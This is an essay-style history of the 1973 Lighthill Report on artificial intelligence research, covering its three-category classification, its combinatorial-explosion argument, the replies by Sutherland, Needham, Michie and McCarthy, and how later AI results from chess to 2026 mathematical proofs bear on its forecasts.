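# The Lighthill Report of 1973: its case against artificial intelligence research

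## What was the Lighthill Report, and how did it divide AI research?

The Lighthill Report is a survey of artificial intelligence (AI) research that the British mathematician Sir James Lighthill wrote in 1972 for the Science Research Council (SRC), then the main public funder of science in British universities. Its formal title is "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey", and the SRC published it in 1973 with comments by four other scientists. Lighthill sorted the research into three categories. He saw respectable if disappointing progress in category A, the automation of particular tasks, and in category C, computer models of the nervous system. He judged category B, the work meant to join the two, a failure. The historian Jon Agar notes in *What is science for?* (2020) that many accounts treat these criticisms as a major cause of the slump in British AI research later called the "AI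 winter".

### The reviewer and the field

Lighthill's subject was fluid dynamics, the mathematics of how liquids and gases move. The *Catalogue of the papers and correspondence of Sir (Michael) James Lighthill* (Harper and Powell, 2009) traces his career from wartime work on supersonic flight to a chair at Manchester at 26, then to the directorship of the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, where he had 8,000 staff and worked on the wings of Concorde. In 1969 he became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge. By then he was also working in biology, studying blood flow and how fish swim. None of this work was in AI, but he had some practice judging other people's research programmes. In 1966 he sat on a panel that examined Britain's work on nuclear fusion, and he and one colleague disagreed with the rest and wrote a minority report.

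In 1972, British AI research was done mainly at Edinburgh and Sussex, and Edinburgh had the largest group. Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park who had become Reader in Surgical Science, started the group in a flat in 1963. In 1966 it became the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception. Michie persuaded two Cambridge scientists to join him: Richard Gregory, a psychologist, and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had become interested in how the brain stores information. *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024) records that a large SRC grant paid for the department, and counts Edinburgh among the few places in the world then working on AI, with Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. The department's researchers wrote a programming language, POP-2, and built a robot called Freddy.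 A neighbouring unit under Bernard Meltzer worked on theorem proving by computer.

The founders of the Edinburgh department never agreed on its purpose. Michie wanted design principles for intelligent robots, while Gregory and Longuet-Higgins wanted computer models that would help explain human thinking. The disagreement continued after Gregory left in 1970 and the university split the department into separate units within a School of Artificial Intelligence. Howe (2007), who took over Gregory's group, writes in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* that the SRC called in Lighthill because it had heard about the discord.

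Another explanation, from Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, is that the SRC feared British AI was not delivering what its researchers had promised, at a time when both main centres wanted money for expensive American computers. In his introduction, Lighthill mentions only that grant applications were increasing and came from so many disciplines that the council needed a general view. The SRC could easily have had all three reasons in mind.

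### The commission

Brian Flowers, the SRC's chairman, wrote to Lighthill on 20 September 1971 to ask for an assessment of AI, "its achievements, its practitioners, its promise and its needs". Flowers had a stake in the matter beyond his role as chairman. The Centre for Scientific Archives' *FLOWERS, Brian Hilton* lists the establishment of the SRC's Engineering Board among his achievements, and that board paid for AI as a branch of computer science.

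According to the letter, as quoted by Harper and Powell, such a review would also be invaluable in forming policy for research in "this very complex field". That passage contains no request for a particular verdict, but Agar concludes from the archive that the SRC gave preliminary guidance for a report that looked independent. It is harder to establish how much this guidance influenced Lighthill, because Agar also traces the criticisms to a view of good research that Lighthill had held throughout his career.

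Lighthill's papers contain a list of outside people to approach. It includes computer scientists such as Roger Needham of Cambridge, but also the molecular biologist Sydney Brenner, two phoneticians from University College London and a speech researcher from the Post Office. Lighthill wrote to Michie in February 1972 and visited Edinburgh. He later put the work at thirty-nine whole days and charged £12.60 a day, or £491.40 in total. He submitted the report to Flowers on 23 March 1972.

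He then revised it, and the text people quote is dated July 1972. The SRC held a weekend meeting on AI that September and published the report in April 1973, in a volume subtitled "a paper symposium". The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains the whole volume.

Lighthill mentions that the published report omits all his specific comments on British research, which the council had seen. Stuart Sutherland seems to respond to one of them in his printed reply, where he disputes a remark about a group at Edinburgh that does not appear in the published report. The omission left British readers unsure what Lighthill meant. Michie asked whether his verdict on robots applied to robotics in the United Kingdom and, if it did, why he had not said so plainly.

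### Who replied

Four people commented in the paper symposium. Sutherland, professor of experimental psychology at Sussex, wrote the main reply and defended category B. Needham, of the Computer Laboratory at Cambridge, basically agreed with Lighthill. Longuet-Higgins, still at Edinburgh, also agreed with most of the report, though he thought Lighthill cared too much about the brain's hardware and too little about its software. Michie rejected the classification and much of the argument Lighthill based on it. Needham remarked that most of the contributors, himself included, were not experts in AI.

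The best-known reply came from outside the volume, in a 1974 review of the report by John McCarthy of Stanford in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. McCarthy had coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal, as Nils Nilsson recalls in the introduction to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007). He had won the Turing Award, a major prize in computing, in 1971.

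### How good was the survey?

In *Artificial Intelligence* (1972), Lighthill describes the report as an account of how AI looks "to a lay person after two months" of reading, letters and conversations. He calls it a "highly personal view", meant to help other lay people on the council before they turned to specialist reports. He declined to write a summary because he thought such a report was valuable only to those who read all of it.

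Lighthill thanks 51 people by name, which makes his survey look more thorough than it was. The list includes McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nilsson, Bertram Raphael and J. A. Robinson, all leading figures in American AI. Michie, in his comment in Lighthill and colleagues, objected that Lighthill had never asked these five for their opinions and had only read their work. Lighthill does say that the report owes much to "published work" as well as to letters and conversations, but he gives a single list for all of these, so a reader could hardly have told whom he had consulted and whose work he had only read.

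Not consulting the Americans mattered because Michie estimated that their effort was at least twenty times as large as the British one. Asking them might not have changed Lighthill's mind, but it would have exposed the classification, before he based a report on it, to people who did not recognise it. Michie also implied that Lighthill had visited Edinburgh without asking to see the robot work there.

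A related complaint, in McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, is that Lighthill refers to many authors but to no specific papers. That is slightly unfair, because Lighthill devotes a whole postscript to one doctoral thesis, by Terry Winograd of MIT. For most of his judgements, though, he cites no work that a reader could check.

### Category A: advanced automation

Lighthill divided the field by what researchers were ultimately trying to achieve. His category A, advanced automation, covered work that aimed to replace human beings with machines for specific purposes. He regarded this work as an extension of ordinary automation and thought it should be judged the same way, by whether it beat conventional engineering. His industrial examples included machines that read print and handwriting, recognise speech, translate between languages, assemble whole products or pack containers.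 His military examples included codebreaking and guided missiles. He also put in this category theorem proving, programs that infer the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements, and devices for hostile places such as space.

He saw two themes in all this work. One is the storage and retrieval of information, which depends on what he calls a knowledge base, the facts and rules that a program stores and uses. In the chemistry programs, for example, the knowledge base holds what chemists know about how a molecule's structure affects its mass spectrum, a measurement of the fragments the molecule breaks into.

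The other theme is problem solving. Lighthill pictures a problem as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Each point is a state the system can be in, and each line is a permitted move between states. Solving the problem means finding a path, preferably the shortest, from the starting point to the goal.

A program soon has far too many possible paths to try them all, so programmers give it heuristics, which are rules of thumb about where to look first. Needham's example is the rule that to get from Cambridge to Edinburgh, you first go to London. The rule saves a great deal of searching and usually gives a sensible route, but nobody can prove that it always gives the best one. Lighthill used the word differently, for methods that rely on a large store of human experience with the type of problem at hand, a usage McCarthy called non-standard. When Lighthill says that only heuristic methods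 work, he means methods of this kind.

### Category C: the central nervous system

Lighthill discussed C second because he thought its aims were as clear as those of A. C stands for computer-based research on the central nervous system. Researchers build computer models of what the nervous system does and compare the models' behaviour with experimental data. Some models concern particular regions, such as the cerebellar cortex or parts of the visual cortex. Others deal with psychological functions: memory, pattern recognition, language use, or the order in which children acquire abstract concepts.

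Lighthill deliberately avoided the word "brain" because he thought it suggested conscious thought to lay readers, and he wanted to include emotions and the way animals coordinate perception with movement. He stressed that this use of computers was not unusual. Physicists and chemists already tested most of their theories on them, and biologists were starting to do the same. Category C was therefore part of the life sciences and most closely related to neurobiology and psychology, while category A was most closely related to computer science and control engineering.

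### Category B: the bridge

B stands for both "bridge" and "building robots". Lighthill defines a robot as an automatic device that mimics some range of human functions but is not meant to replace human beings in any useful activity. This definition is odd by present-day standards because it excludes industrial robots, which do useful work, and allows a robot to have no body. For example, Lighthill counts Winograd's program, which held typed conversations in English about blocks on an imaginary table, as a robot.

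The human functions in question were hand-eye coordination, visual scene analysis, natural language use and common-sense problem solving. Robots performed them only within a small universe of discourse, meaning the limited set of things that a program can deal with. For Winograd's program, this was a table top and its blocks. Lighthill thought these universes were small partly because computers had limited power. He also reported some researchers' argument that games made good test cases because they leave plenty of room for ingenuity and require little programming effort on inessential detail.

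Lighthill gives two official reasons for building robots and calls them serious. General knowledge about automatic devices might prove useful in practical automation, which would help A, and a machine that mimics a human function might help someone form a theory of that function, which would help C. He also suggests less official reasons. People have long found robots captivating, from the medieval homunculus to *Frankenstein*, and he wonders whether male scientists build them to make up for being unable to give birth. His evidence is that robots mostly play games, do puzzles and stack bricks, as children do. He admits that he may be quite wrong about this. The speculation was unwise in a funding review, and Sutherland easily answered that a scientist's unconscious motives have no bearing on the value of the work.

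### Why everything depends on B

If only A and C existed, they would still share some vocabulary, since people in both talk about pattern recognition, language and learning. But Lighthill argues that the shared words exaggerate the overlap, because making a machine do something useful need not resemble finding out how the nervous system does it. An engineer who wants a machine to read addresses can use any method that works, while a psychologist needs the method that people use. He says there would then be every reason to give A and C separate funding and university departments. So the case for AI as a single field "depends critically" on whether there is a category between them, and on whether the work in it is worth doing. Nobody disputed that a great deal of this work existed, but Lighthill doubted that there were good reasons to fund it.

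Lighthill's argument combines two claims that can be accepted separately. The first is that AI is a coherent field only if something joins A and C. The second is that the joining work, B, is valuable mainly for what it contributes to A and C. Lighthill's critics chiefly disputed the second claim, arguing that the study of intelligence in general has its own aims. If they were right, B could contribute little to A or C for years and still be good science. Lighthill did not argue for the second claim at any length but included it in his definition of B.

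Agar found that Michie had drawn a very similar three-part picture in a 1964 report to the SRC on the state of computing science. Michie's version was a dumbbell, with advanced computer science and automation at one end, research on the nervous system at the other, and a bridge with a question mark between them. Agar thinks the two pictures are so alike that Lighthill must have taken his from Michie's, directly or indirectly, which is a reasonable inference from the likeness. But they differ in an important way. Michie's bridge was a channel of communication, and he placed machine intelligence, his own subject, inside the automation end, close to the bridge. Lighthill moved much of that subject onto the bridge itself, where it had to be justified by what it carried between the two ends.

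It was not always obvious which category a project belonged in. Lighthill put chess programs in B, as examples of problem solving in an artificial little world. McCarthy, summarising the report, mistakenly listed computer chess under A, and remarked that people often worked on it to study the structure of intelligent behaviour and not for its own sake. The mistake is understandable, since A included problem solving and theorem proving, and chess programs use methods that are hard to tell apart from those used in either. Michie noticed that Lighthill had put a robot packing parcels in A but chess in B, and concluded that B was a label for any experimental programming without an obvious application to A or C.

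## Did the combinatorial explosion rule out general-purpose programs?

Lighthill thought many of the field's disappointments had one general cause, the combinatorial explosion, which is the very fast growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as its problem gets larger. He was right about programs that search without guidance. But his argument does not rule out general-purpose programs, because he assumed that people must supply the guidance separately for each field, and programs have since learned to guide their own searches.

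### The steps of the argument

Lighthill never set the whole argument out in one place, but his survey in Lighthill and colleagues contains all the parts:

1. As a program's knowledge base grows, the number of ways to combine its contents grows far faster.
2. Faster computers help very little, because the explosion soon cancels the gain.
3. Only heuristic methods work.
4. Heuristics come from people who already know how to solve that type of problem, so a program works well only in the field its authors prepared it for.
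5. Nobody should expect, in the 20th century, a highly general program that can learn or organise itself while handling a large knowledge base.

Lighthill's conclusion was a forecast, which he attributed to students of the subject in general, and he declined to speculate about anything after 2000. He was arguing against some scientists who had written to him that the 1980s might bring "an all-purpose intelligence on a human-scale knowledge base".

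### How fast the possibilities multiply

Lighthill defined the combinatorial explosion by the number of ways of grouping the elements of a knowledge base according to given rules. He gave no formula, but the simplest case is the number of subsets. If a program has n facts and can include or leave out each one, there are 2^n possible groups. Ten facts give 1,024 groups, 20 give about a million, and 300 give about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A machine 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more facts in the same time, however many it could handle before.

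In his reply, Sutherland restated the argument by counting paths instead. If a program has n choices at each step and a solution takes r steps, there are n^r paths. (The online copy of the reply has lost the exponent and prints only "n".) The difficulty then comes from the length of the solution, and extra knowledge can help by reducing the number of choices worth trying. In Lighthill's version, it comes from the amount of knowledge, so a program that knows more has more to sort through. Lighthill needed this version for his claim about large knowledge bases, but chess, his most detailed example, fits Sutherland's better.

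A huge number of possibilities does not by itself make a problem hard. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders, yet a standard method sorts it with fewer than 250 comparisons between two cards. The explosion stops a program only when the problem has no structure that lets the program avoid checking every possibility, or when nobody has found that structure.

### Chess, pruning and A*

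A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. A program that looks four moves ahead, two by each player, must judge 35^4, or about 1.5 million, final positions. If it looks eight moves ahead, it must judge 35^8, or about 2.25 trillion. A machine 1,000 times faster could look log 1,000 / log 35, or about 1.94, moves further ahead in the same time, which is less than one extra move by each player.

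But a program can skip most of these positions and still choose the same move by using alpha-beta pruning, which Michie listed in his comment among the field's results. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level and then examines a second. If the first reply it considers wins the opponent a rook, it can reject the second move without examining the other 34 replies, because that reply already makes the second move worse than the first.

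The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. In the worst order it saves nothing. In the best order, the number of final positions for an even number of turns d falls from 35^d to 2 × 35^(d/2) − 1:

| Turns ahead | Final positions, full search | Final positions, best-case pruning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 |
| 6 | about 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
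| 8 | about 2.25 trillion | 3,001,249 |

The growth is still exponential, but the program can look about twice as far ahead for the same work. The pruning rule, which Lighthill does not mention, contains no knowledge of chess and works equally well in draughts.

Needham pointed out that there was at least one general principle about heuristics, the Hart-Nilsson-Raphael theorem of 1968. It concerns a search method now called A*. At each stage, A* extends the partial route with the lowest value of f = g + h, where g is the distance covered so far and h is an estimate of the distance left. On Needham's journey from Cambridge to Edinburgh, h could be the straight-line distance to Edinburgh. Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael proved that if h never overestimates, the method finds a shortest route. They also showed that, under some further conditions, no method with the same information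 can guarantee this while examining fewer places.

Lighthill overstated the case when he wrote that a heuristic program of this kind needs "stored values of a human estimate" of how near each point is to the goal. A program can calculate straight-line distances from a map's coordinates, so a person only has to contribute the idea of using them. Still, the theorem does not provide good estimates where nobody has any. If h is zero everywhere, A* searches outward from the start in all directions, and the combinatorial explosion returns. Needham himself doubted that there was "much to dig for here".

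### The evidence from category A

Lighthill's best evidence was theorem proving. Logicians had shown that a mechanical procedure will eventually find a proof of any statement that follows from a set of axioms in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". In the 1950s and early 1960s this made people optimistic about running such procedures on computers. But such a program combines statements to get new ones, then combines the new ones with everything it already has, and most of the results are irrelevant to the theorem. Lighthill reported that the researchers most involved had come to stress how quickly the combinatorial explosion cancelled the gains from faster machines.

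The other failures Lighthill described were also real, but he blamed the combinatorial explosion for few of them. Printed characters had proved surprisingly difficult for machines to read, and handwriting seemed "completely out of reach". Speech recognition worked only for very small vocabularies, and he thought the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". He blamed the explosion for limiting programs that learned from more and more speakers to vocabularies of about ten words, the size of the set of digits.

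Lighthill relied on a 1966 review of machine translation by the US National Academy of Sciences, which found that enormous sums had produced very little useful result. He expected no early improvement, because a translation program seemed to need detailed knowledge of the text's subject. Needham accepted that machine translation had failed as technology, but not that the work had been worthless. He wrote that its researchers had already seen that a program must combine grammar with meaning and use heuristics to shorten searches through large stores of word meanings.

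Lighthill also compared AI with ordinary engineering. Smith's Aviation had used classical control methods to build an automatic landing system that landed large aircraft better than human pilots did. The Air Registration Board had certified it after demanding a failure rate below 1 in 10 million. Another British firm used conventional programming to measure metal grains and blood cells in microscope images. These examples show what a funder could get for its money in 1972, but they are hardly evidence about whether a general program is possible.

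The success Lighthill praised most was DENDRAL, a program that took a compound's mass spectrum and chemical formula and listed the molecular structures that fitted, with the most plausible first. The number of ways to join atoms explodes as molecules get larger, but DENDRAL used detailed rules about how molecules break up to exclude most of the candidates. Lighthill credited its success to extremely careful study of this chemistry.

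Lighthill read the record in chess the same way. After 25 years of work, the best programs played like experienced amateurs in English county clubs, and masters beat them easily. They chose moves with an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position as a weighted sum of its features. People had devised the features and weights, so he concluded that "the intelligence contribution is human" and that the computer added mainly speed. This was a largely fair description of the programs of 1972.

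### The replies

Sutherland thought the combinatorial explosion was Lighthill's only serious argument against category B, and answered that AI researchers had known about it for years. McCarthy wrote that the field had recognised it from the beginning, since the usual purpose of a heuristic is to reduce it. He conceded that some people had briefly expected too much from general-purpose heuristics in theorem proving. These replies answer the charge that researchers had failed to see the problem, but they don't show that researchers could solve it.

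Sutherland's answer on heuristics is better. He argued that it doesn't matter whether a person supplied them, because finding out how to express knowledge so that a program can use it is a scientific problem in its own right. He called Lighthill's doubt that heuristics could ever cope with very large knowledge bases "almost an act of faith", because nobody could yet know. But he admitted that there was no solution in sight for getting a program to create its own heuristics. The two men therefore agreed about what programs could do in 1972, but disagreed about whether their limits were a reason to stop the research or to pursue it.

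McCarthy treated the need for detailed knowledge, which Lighthill had presented as a disappointment, as the subject of the research. He thought the hard problem was how to represent knowledge of the world in a program at all. He wrote that most researchers thought they needed more progress on this before programs could acquire much knowledge automatically.

McCarthy also thought the landing system was a poor comparison. It relied on radio signals to fix the aircraft's position and on a straight runway that was sure to be clear. To land on an unprepared dirt strip, a machine would have to find the strip by sight, tell it apart from roads, and notice cows, potholes and mud. That would need AI, and so would driving a car in an uncontrolled environment, which he considered even harder.

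He corrected Lighthill about where the heuristics in chess programs lay. Experiments had shown that a program usually went wrong because it had never examined the right line of play, and less often because it had misjudged the position at the end of a line. The rules for choosing which lines to examine therefore mattered more than the evaluation function. He expected master-level play to need more than better search, probably some way for programs to recognise and use general patterns on the board.

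### The record up to 2000

McCarthy mentioned that he would lose £250 if chess programs had not improved enough by 1978. His bet was with David Levy, a chess master whom Lighthill thanked in his report. Levy had wagered in 1968 that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the deciding match against the program Chess 4.7 by 3½ to 1½, but the program won one game and drew another, so it was already well above county-club standard.

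In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. It examined about 200 million positions a second. A machine that is a million times faster can look fewer than four turns further ahead by exhaustive search, but nearly eight with ideal pruning, and a few extra turns made a program play much better. So Lighthill underestimated what speed could do in chess. McCarthy was wrong too, since Deep Blue succeeded mainly through a faster and better-directed search. In other respects Deep Blue fitted Lighthill's account, since engineers and grandmasters had built its evaluation function and it could only play chess.

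By the late 1990s, an AT&T system could read handwriting well enough to process the amounts on millions of American bank cheques a day. It used a neural network, a program that adjusts many internal weights until its outputs match labelled examples, so nobody had to write rules for recognising a 7. But this was a narrow task, and unrestricted handwriting was still difficult.

Speech recognition programs avoided the combinatorial explosion by using the structure of the problem. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^30 possible ten-word sentences. But if a program scores each word only by how well it fits the sound and how often it follows the previous word, it needs to keep only the best sequence ending in each word at each position. It can then find the best sentence with about 9 million comparisons, leaving aside the problem of where one word ends and the next begins. By 1997, people could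 buy home computer programs that used methods of this type, with scores learned from recordings, to take dictation in ordinary continuous speech.

There were also early signs that programs could produce their own heuristics. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM wrote TD-Gammon, which learned to judge backgammon positions by playing against itself and came close to the best human players, although later versions included some features that Tesauro had designed. In 1997 Richard Korf used a variant of A* to find shortest solutions to Rubik's Cube, which has about 4.3 × 10^19 positions. His program relied on stored estimates of the distance to the goal, as Lighthill said such programs must, but a computer had calculated them by exhaustively solving parts of the puzzle.

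Lighthill's forecast nevertheless held. In 2000 no program could learn from a large body of knowledge in many fields and use it to solve problems in all of them. Machine translation was still poor outside narrow subjects such as Canadian weather bulletins. It became widely useful only later, when programs learned from very large collections of translated text. The driving problem McCarthy had raised took until 2020, when Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix.

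### Programs that learn their own guidance

DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, was a much clearer counterexample to the claim that heuristics come from people. Its designers gave it the rules of chess but no human games and no evaluation function. It played against itself and used the results to train a neural network to estimate which moves were worth examining and who was likely to win. It therefore learned both to choose lines, which McCarthy had stressed, and to evaluate positions, which Lighthill had stressed. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs, it won 155 games and lost 6, while examining about 60,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

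The same method also mastered Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. But a defender of Lighthill could reply that board games are tiny universes of discourse with exact rules, where a program can play millions of games and always find out who won. AlphaZero showed that a program could learn its own heuristics, but it was not general-purpose.

That defence is harder to maintain for research mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture. According to the conjecture, which dates from 1991, waves can focus very sharply but only for a short time. The proof covers every dimension and has been confirmed in the proof-checking language Lean. According to Yang Liang (2026), in a Chinese-language report for DoNews, the key step was a newly constructed auxiliary equation. Nobody could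 have found such a proof by enumeration, because even a short proof of 1,000 symbols, drawn from an alphabet of 50, is one of about 10^1,699 possible strings.

The models that do this work are not specialised in the way Lighthill expected. OpenAI described the one that settled a well-known geometry problem in May 2026 as a general-purpose reasoning model, neither trained specifically for mathematics nor set up to search through proof strategies. The results do not always require enormous computing power either. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined 372 problems on which OpenAI had reported solutions or progress in October 2026. They estimated that a result took, on average, about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces.

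Some results did take far more. Quanta Magazine reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had used 10,000 AI agents to show that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Fluid flow was Lighthill's subject. Even 10,000 agents can try only a negligible fraction of the possible proofs, so they too need good guidance about what to try.

The best remaining defence of Lighthill is that language models get much of that guidance from people. They learn first from an enormous amount of human writing, which makes them heuristic programs in his sense. He was right that general problem solving would depend on a great deal of knowledge, but he wrongly inferred that programmers would have to study each field and build its knowledge into a separate program. A single learning method can absorb knowledge from many fields at once, and further training by trial and error can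 improve on that knowledge.

The part of his argument about unguided search still stands. One example is a problem with n switches and a list of rules, each requiring at least one of three named switches to be in its specified position. Trying every setting takes up to 2^n attempts, the same number as for Lighthill's subsets. Computer scientists long accepted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that no method can avoid exponential growth on this problem. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that it is false, and both proofs have passed machine checks in Lean. But Alkan (2026), in *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict*, cites outside estimates that the advantage in OpenAI's checked bound appears only beyond about 10^2,389 switches, far more than any computer could store. Engineers who solve large problems of this kind, such as in chip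 design, still depend on heuristics.

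## Had the robot-building research of category B failed?

Category B had not produced a capable robot by 1972, and Lighthill reported that accurately. His conclusion that it had also failed as a bridge between categories A and C was less well supported, because he credited some of its best results to those two categories. His critics added that B had a scientific purpose of its own, though they could point to little finished theory.

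### The robots of 1972

The robot builders had the most trouble with tasks that people find easy. Lighthill's survey describes machines that needed a lot of computer time to tell apart everyday objects with very different shapes, even against a fairly plain background. It took formidable engineering to make a mechanical hand and a camera work together as well as an octopus can learn to use its arms and eyes. Some able researchers had joined the work knowing that it was unlikely to succeed, and they now saw almost no hope of approaching human performance.

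Many theorists had therefore done without the hand and the camera. They gave their programs a written description of some blocks on a table, and the programs worked out how to rearrange them. Lighthill called many of these programs ingenious, but like those in category A, they worked only with a great deal of built-in human knowledge. Attempts at a general problem solver interested psychologists but had always performed badly on actual problems.

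Lighthill also held the field's forecasts against it. He admitted that it might be fairer to judge researchers only by what they had achieved, but able scientists were still writing to him that AI was another step in evolution and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Sutherland replied that wild forecasts have no bearing on the merit of the work. He was right that failed forecasts are weak evidence about the research itself, though they give a funder reason to discount new promises from the same people. Sutherland also denied that the leading researchers were disenchanted, and said a visit to MIT would soon correct that impression.

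Lighthill thought that even a successful robot would have only a small part of what makes people capable. He argued that a problem solver without feelings and relationships cannot tell which problems are the right ones. McCarthy replied in *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), his notes for a television debate with Lighthill, that people could keep that decision for themselves for now.

### The milder verdict on category C

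Category C had disappointed people too. Most of those who had entered it around 1962 told Lighthill that they had been naively optimistic. He still saw a respectable amount of achievement, chiefly in psychology, where computer models had helped separate theories that might be true from those that could not be made to work. He firmly rejected only one proposal, for teaching machines that would converse with pupils in ordinary language, and said the 1970s were the wrong decade to start on it.

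The one specific achievement he named was the concept of the visual buffer store, a memory that holds an image for a fraction of a second after it has disappeared. Sutherland objected that psychologists had borrowed this concept from computer science and had shown by experiment, without any programming, that the store exists. In the best-known experiment, from 1960, George Sperling flashed three rows of four letters for a twentieth of a second. People could name only four or five of the twelve. But if a tone just after the flash told them which row to report, they could name about three of its four letters, whichever row it was, so they must have had most of the twelve letters available for a moment.

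Lighthill could have chosen better examples. David Marr, whom he thanks in his introduction, published a theory in 1969 of how the cerebellum learns movements by changing the strength of certain connections between cells. In the 1980s experimenters found that those connections did change, but they weakened where Marr had expected them to strengthen. Also in 1969, a group around Longuet-Higgins at Edinburgh described the associative net, which Williams and colleagues count as an early neural network. It learned to link pairs of patterns so that one would bring back the other.

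In his review, McCarthy rated AI's contribution to the study of the brain lower than Lighthill did, calling its contributions to neurophysiology small and mostly negative. For example, twenty years of programming had made it implausible that the groups of cells in Donald Hebb's theory of learning could learn much without some further organisation. He thought AI had influenced psychology more, because psychologists had started to explain behaviour by internal data structures that nobody can observe directly.

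Lighthill's verdicts on B and C therefore differed more than the records of the two categories did, mainly because he held them to different standards. He accepted that knowledge of the nervous system was worth pursuing for its own sake, so he could treat slow progress in C as normal for science, but he never made the same allowance for B.

### Winograd's program

The hardest case for Lighthill was Terry Winograd's language program, SHRDLU. It simulated a table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, and a person typed instructions and questions in English. If the person asked for a red block with something on top, the program cleared the top before picking the block up. If an instruction mentioned "the pyramid" when there were several, the program asked which one. It could also answer questions about what it had done and why.

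SHRDLU used its model of the table to interpret sentences. For example, "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" could mean putting the pyramid onto a block that is already in the box, or putting a pyramid that is already on a block into the box. Grammar alone cannot settle which is meant, but the program could look for a blue pyramid on a block and reject the second reading if it found none.

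Lighthill admired the thesis so much that he added a postscript about it. He wrote that some researchers would have shared his view of the field until the thesis appeared, and that it had revived their optimism. He found it a pleasure to read, unlike most AI papers, which he thought were turgid and full of jargon. But he noted that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been "just sufficient" for a slow conversation about a few blocks. He expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend the methods to a much wider subject.

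Lighthill then credited the work mainly to category C, because its clearest influence was on psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Yet he also agreed that the program "can properly be described as a Robot". A robot from category B had therefore changed how researchers in category C thought about language, which is what he had said B was supposed to do. He still argued that one success was not enough, citing the proverb that one swallow does not make a summer.

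Sutherland thought the proverb was particularly out of place, because Winograd had drawn on ten years of earlier work in B. He had written SHRDLU in LISP and MICROPLANNER, programming languages developed by other AI researchers. MICROPLANNER was based on Carl Hewitt's PLANNER, in which a programmer states a goal and the computer tries procedures that might achieve it. Winograd's treatment of grammar resembled William Woods's. If Sutherland was right, funders could not have got SHRDLU without also paying for the research behind it.

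Lighthill was right, however, that SHRDLU would be hard to extend. Nobody turned it into a system that could talk about everyday life, and Winograd himself later gave up the approach.

### What B had given to A and C

Lighthill defined B so that its value depended on what it contributed to the other two categories. The longest entry in the list of contributions was programming languages. Lighthill called some of them invaluable across a wide range of programming, but he discussed them under category A, as a by-product of A and of "associated work" in B. Sutherland claimed that researchers in B had developed the list-processing languages almost entirely alone. These languages let a program build and rearrange chains of data without fixing in advance how much memory each will need. Michie added that ALGOL 60, a general scientific language, had taken its conditional expressions (which choose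 one value if a test succeeds and another if it fails) from McCarthy's work on LISP.

Needham agreed that AI researchers had packaged useful techniques attractively, but denied that they had invented most of them. Backtracking, in which a program that reaches a dead end returns to an earlier choice and tries another, was already very old for a programming technique. Sutherland had presented the idea that a program cannot finish analysing a sentence's grammar before it starts on the meaning as a recent insight. Needham had first met this idea sixteen years earlier, in computer work on language, and it was not new then. He concluded that category B's side effects could not justify it.

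McCarthy conceded in his review that AI's practical contributions had been significant but "mostly peripheral" to its central ideas, and that other programmers might have developed many of them without AI in mind. This weakens the case for paying for B to get better programming languages. But it doesn't support Lighthill's claim that little had passed from B to A and C, since both used what B's researchers had made, whether or not somebody else could have made it.

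### Did B have a purpose of its own?

The more fundamental objection was that Lighthill's definition left B with no aims of its own and so settled the verdict in advance. Sutherland kept the letter B but made it stand for "basic" research. He wrote that its aim was to investigate the mechanisms that could produce intelligent behaviour, describe them formally and find the principles behind them. Under this definition, researchers did not have to show that a mechanism was the cheapest way to do a job, or that any animal used it.

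His best example came from programs that interpret pictures of solid objects. A program that finds lines, joins them into surfaces and only then works out the shapes fails on pictures from a real camera, because some edges leave no clear line and some lines are not edges. The program needs to use its knowledge of possible shapes at every stage. If the most likely shape has an edge where the program found no line, it can return to the original points and look for faint evidence of that edge.

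Sutherland thought this also gave a scientific reason to build physical robots. He said Lighthill had left that reason out while speculating that robot builders were making up for being unable to bear children. When people describe a scene to a program, they do much of the work of seeing for it without noticing, and a program that uses a camera doesn't get that help. Agar traces a related argument, that the cheapest store of information about the real world is the real world itself, to the robot group at the Stanford Research Institute. It was probably first printed in 1968.

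McCarthy defined the field's purpose as the study of problem solving apart from any application or brain. He argued that the method needed depends more on the problem than on who solves it. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. A person and a machine must both pick out the few relevant facts from everything they know. If this is right, researchers can learn about such processes directly, and there is a subject between A and C that neither covers.

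Michie called the subject "intelligence theory" and compared it to aerodynamics, Lighthill's own field. Aerodynamics is the bridge between aircraft design and the study of bird flight because its theory covers both, while wind tunnels are equipment that engineers build to test ideas about air flow. In Michie's view a robot was similar laboratory equipment, and Lighthill had mistaken the equipment for the science. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, defined the goal as a systematic theory of intelligent processes "wherever they may be found". This was broader than Michie's dumbbell diagram of 1964, which had put machine intelligence and computational psychology at opposite ends.

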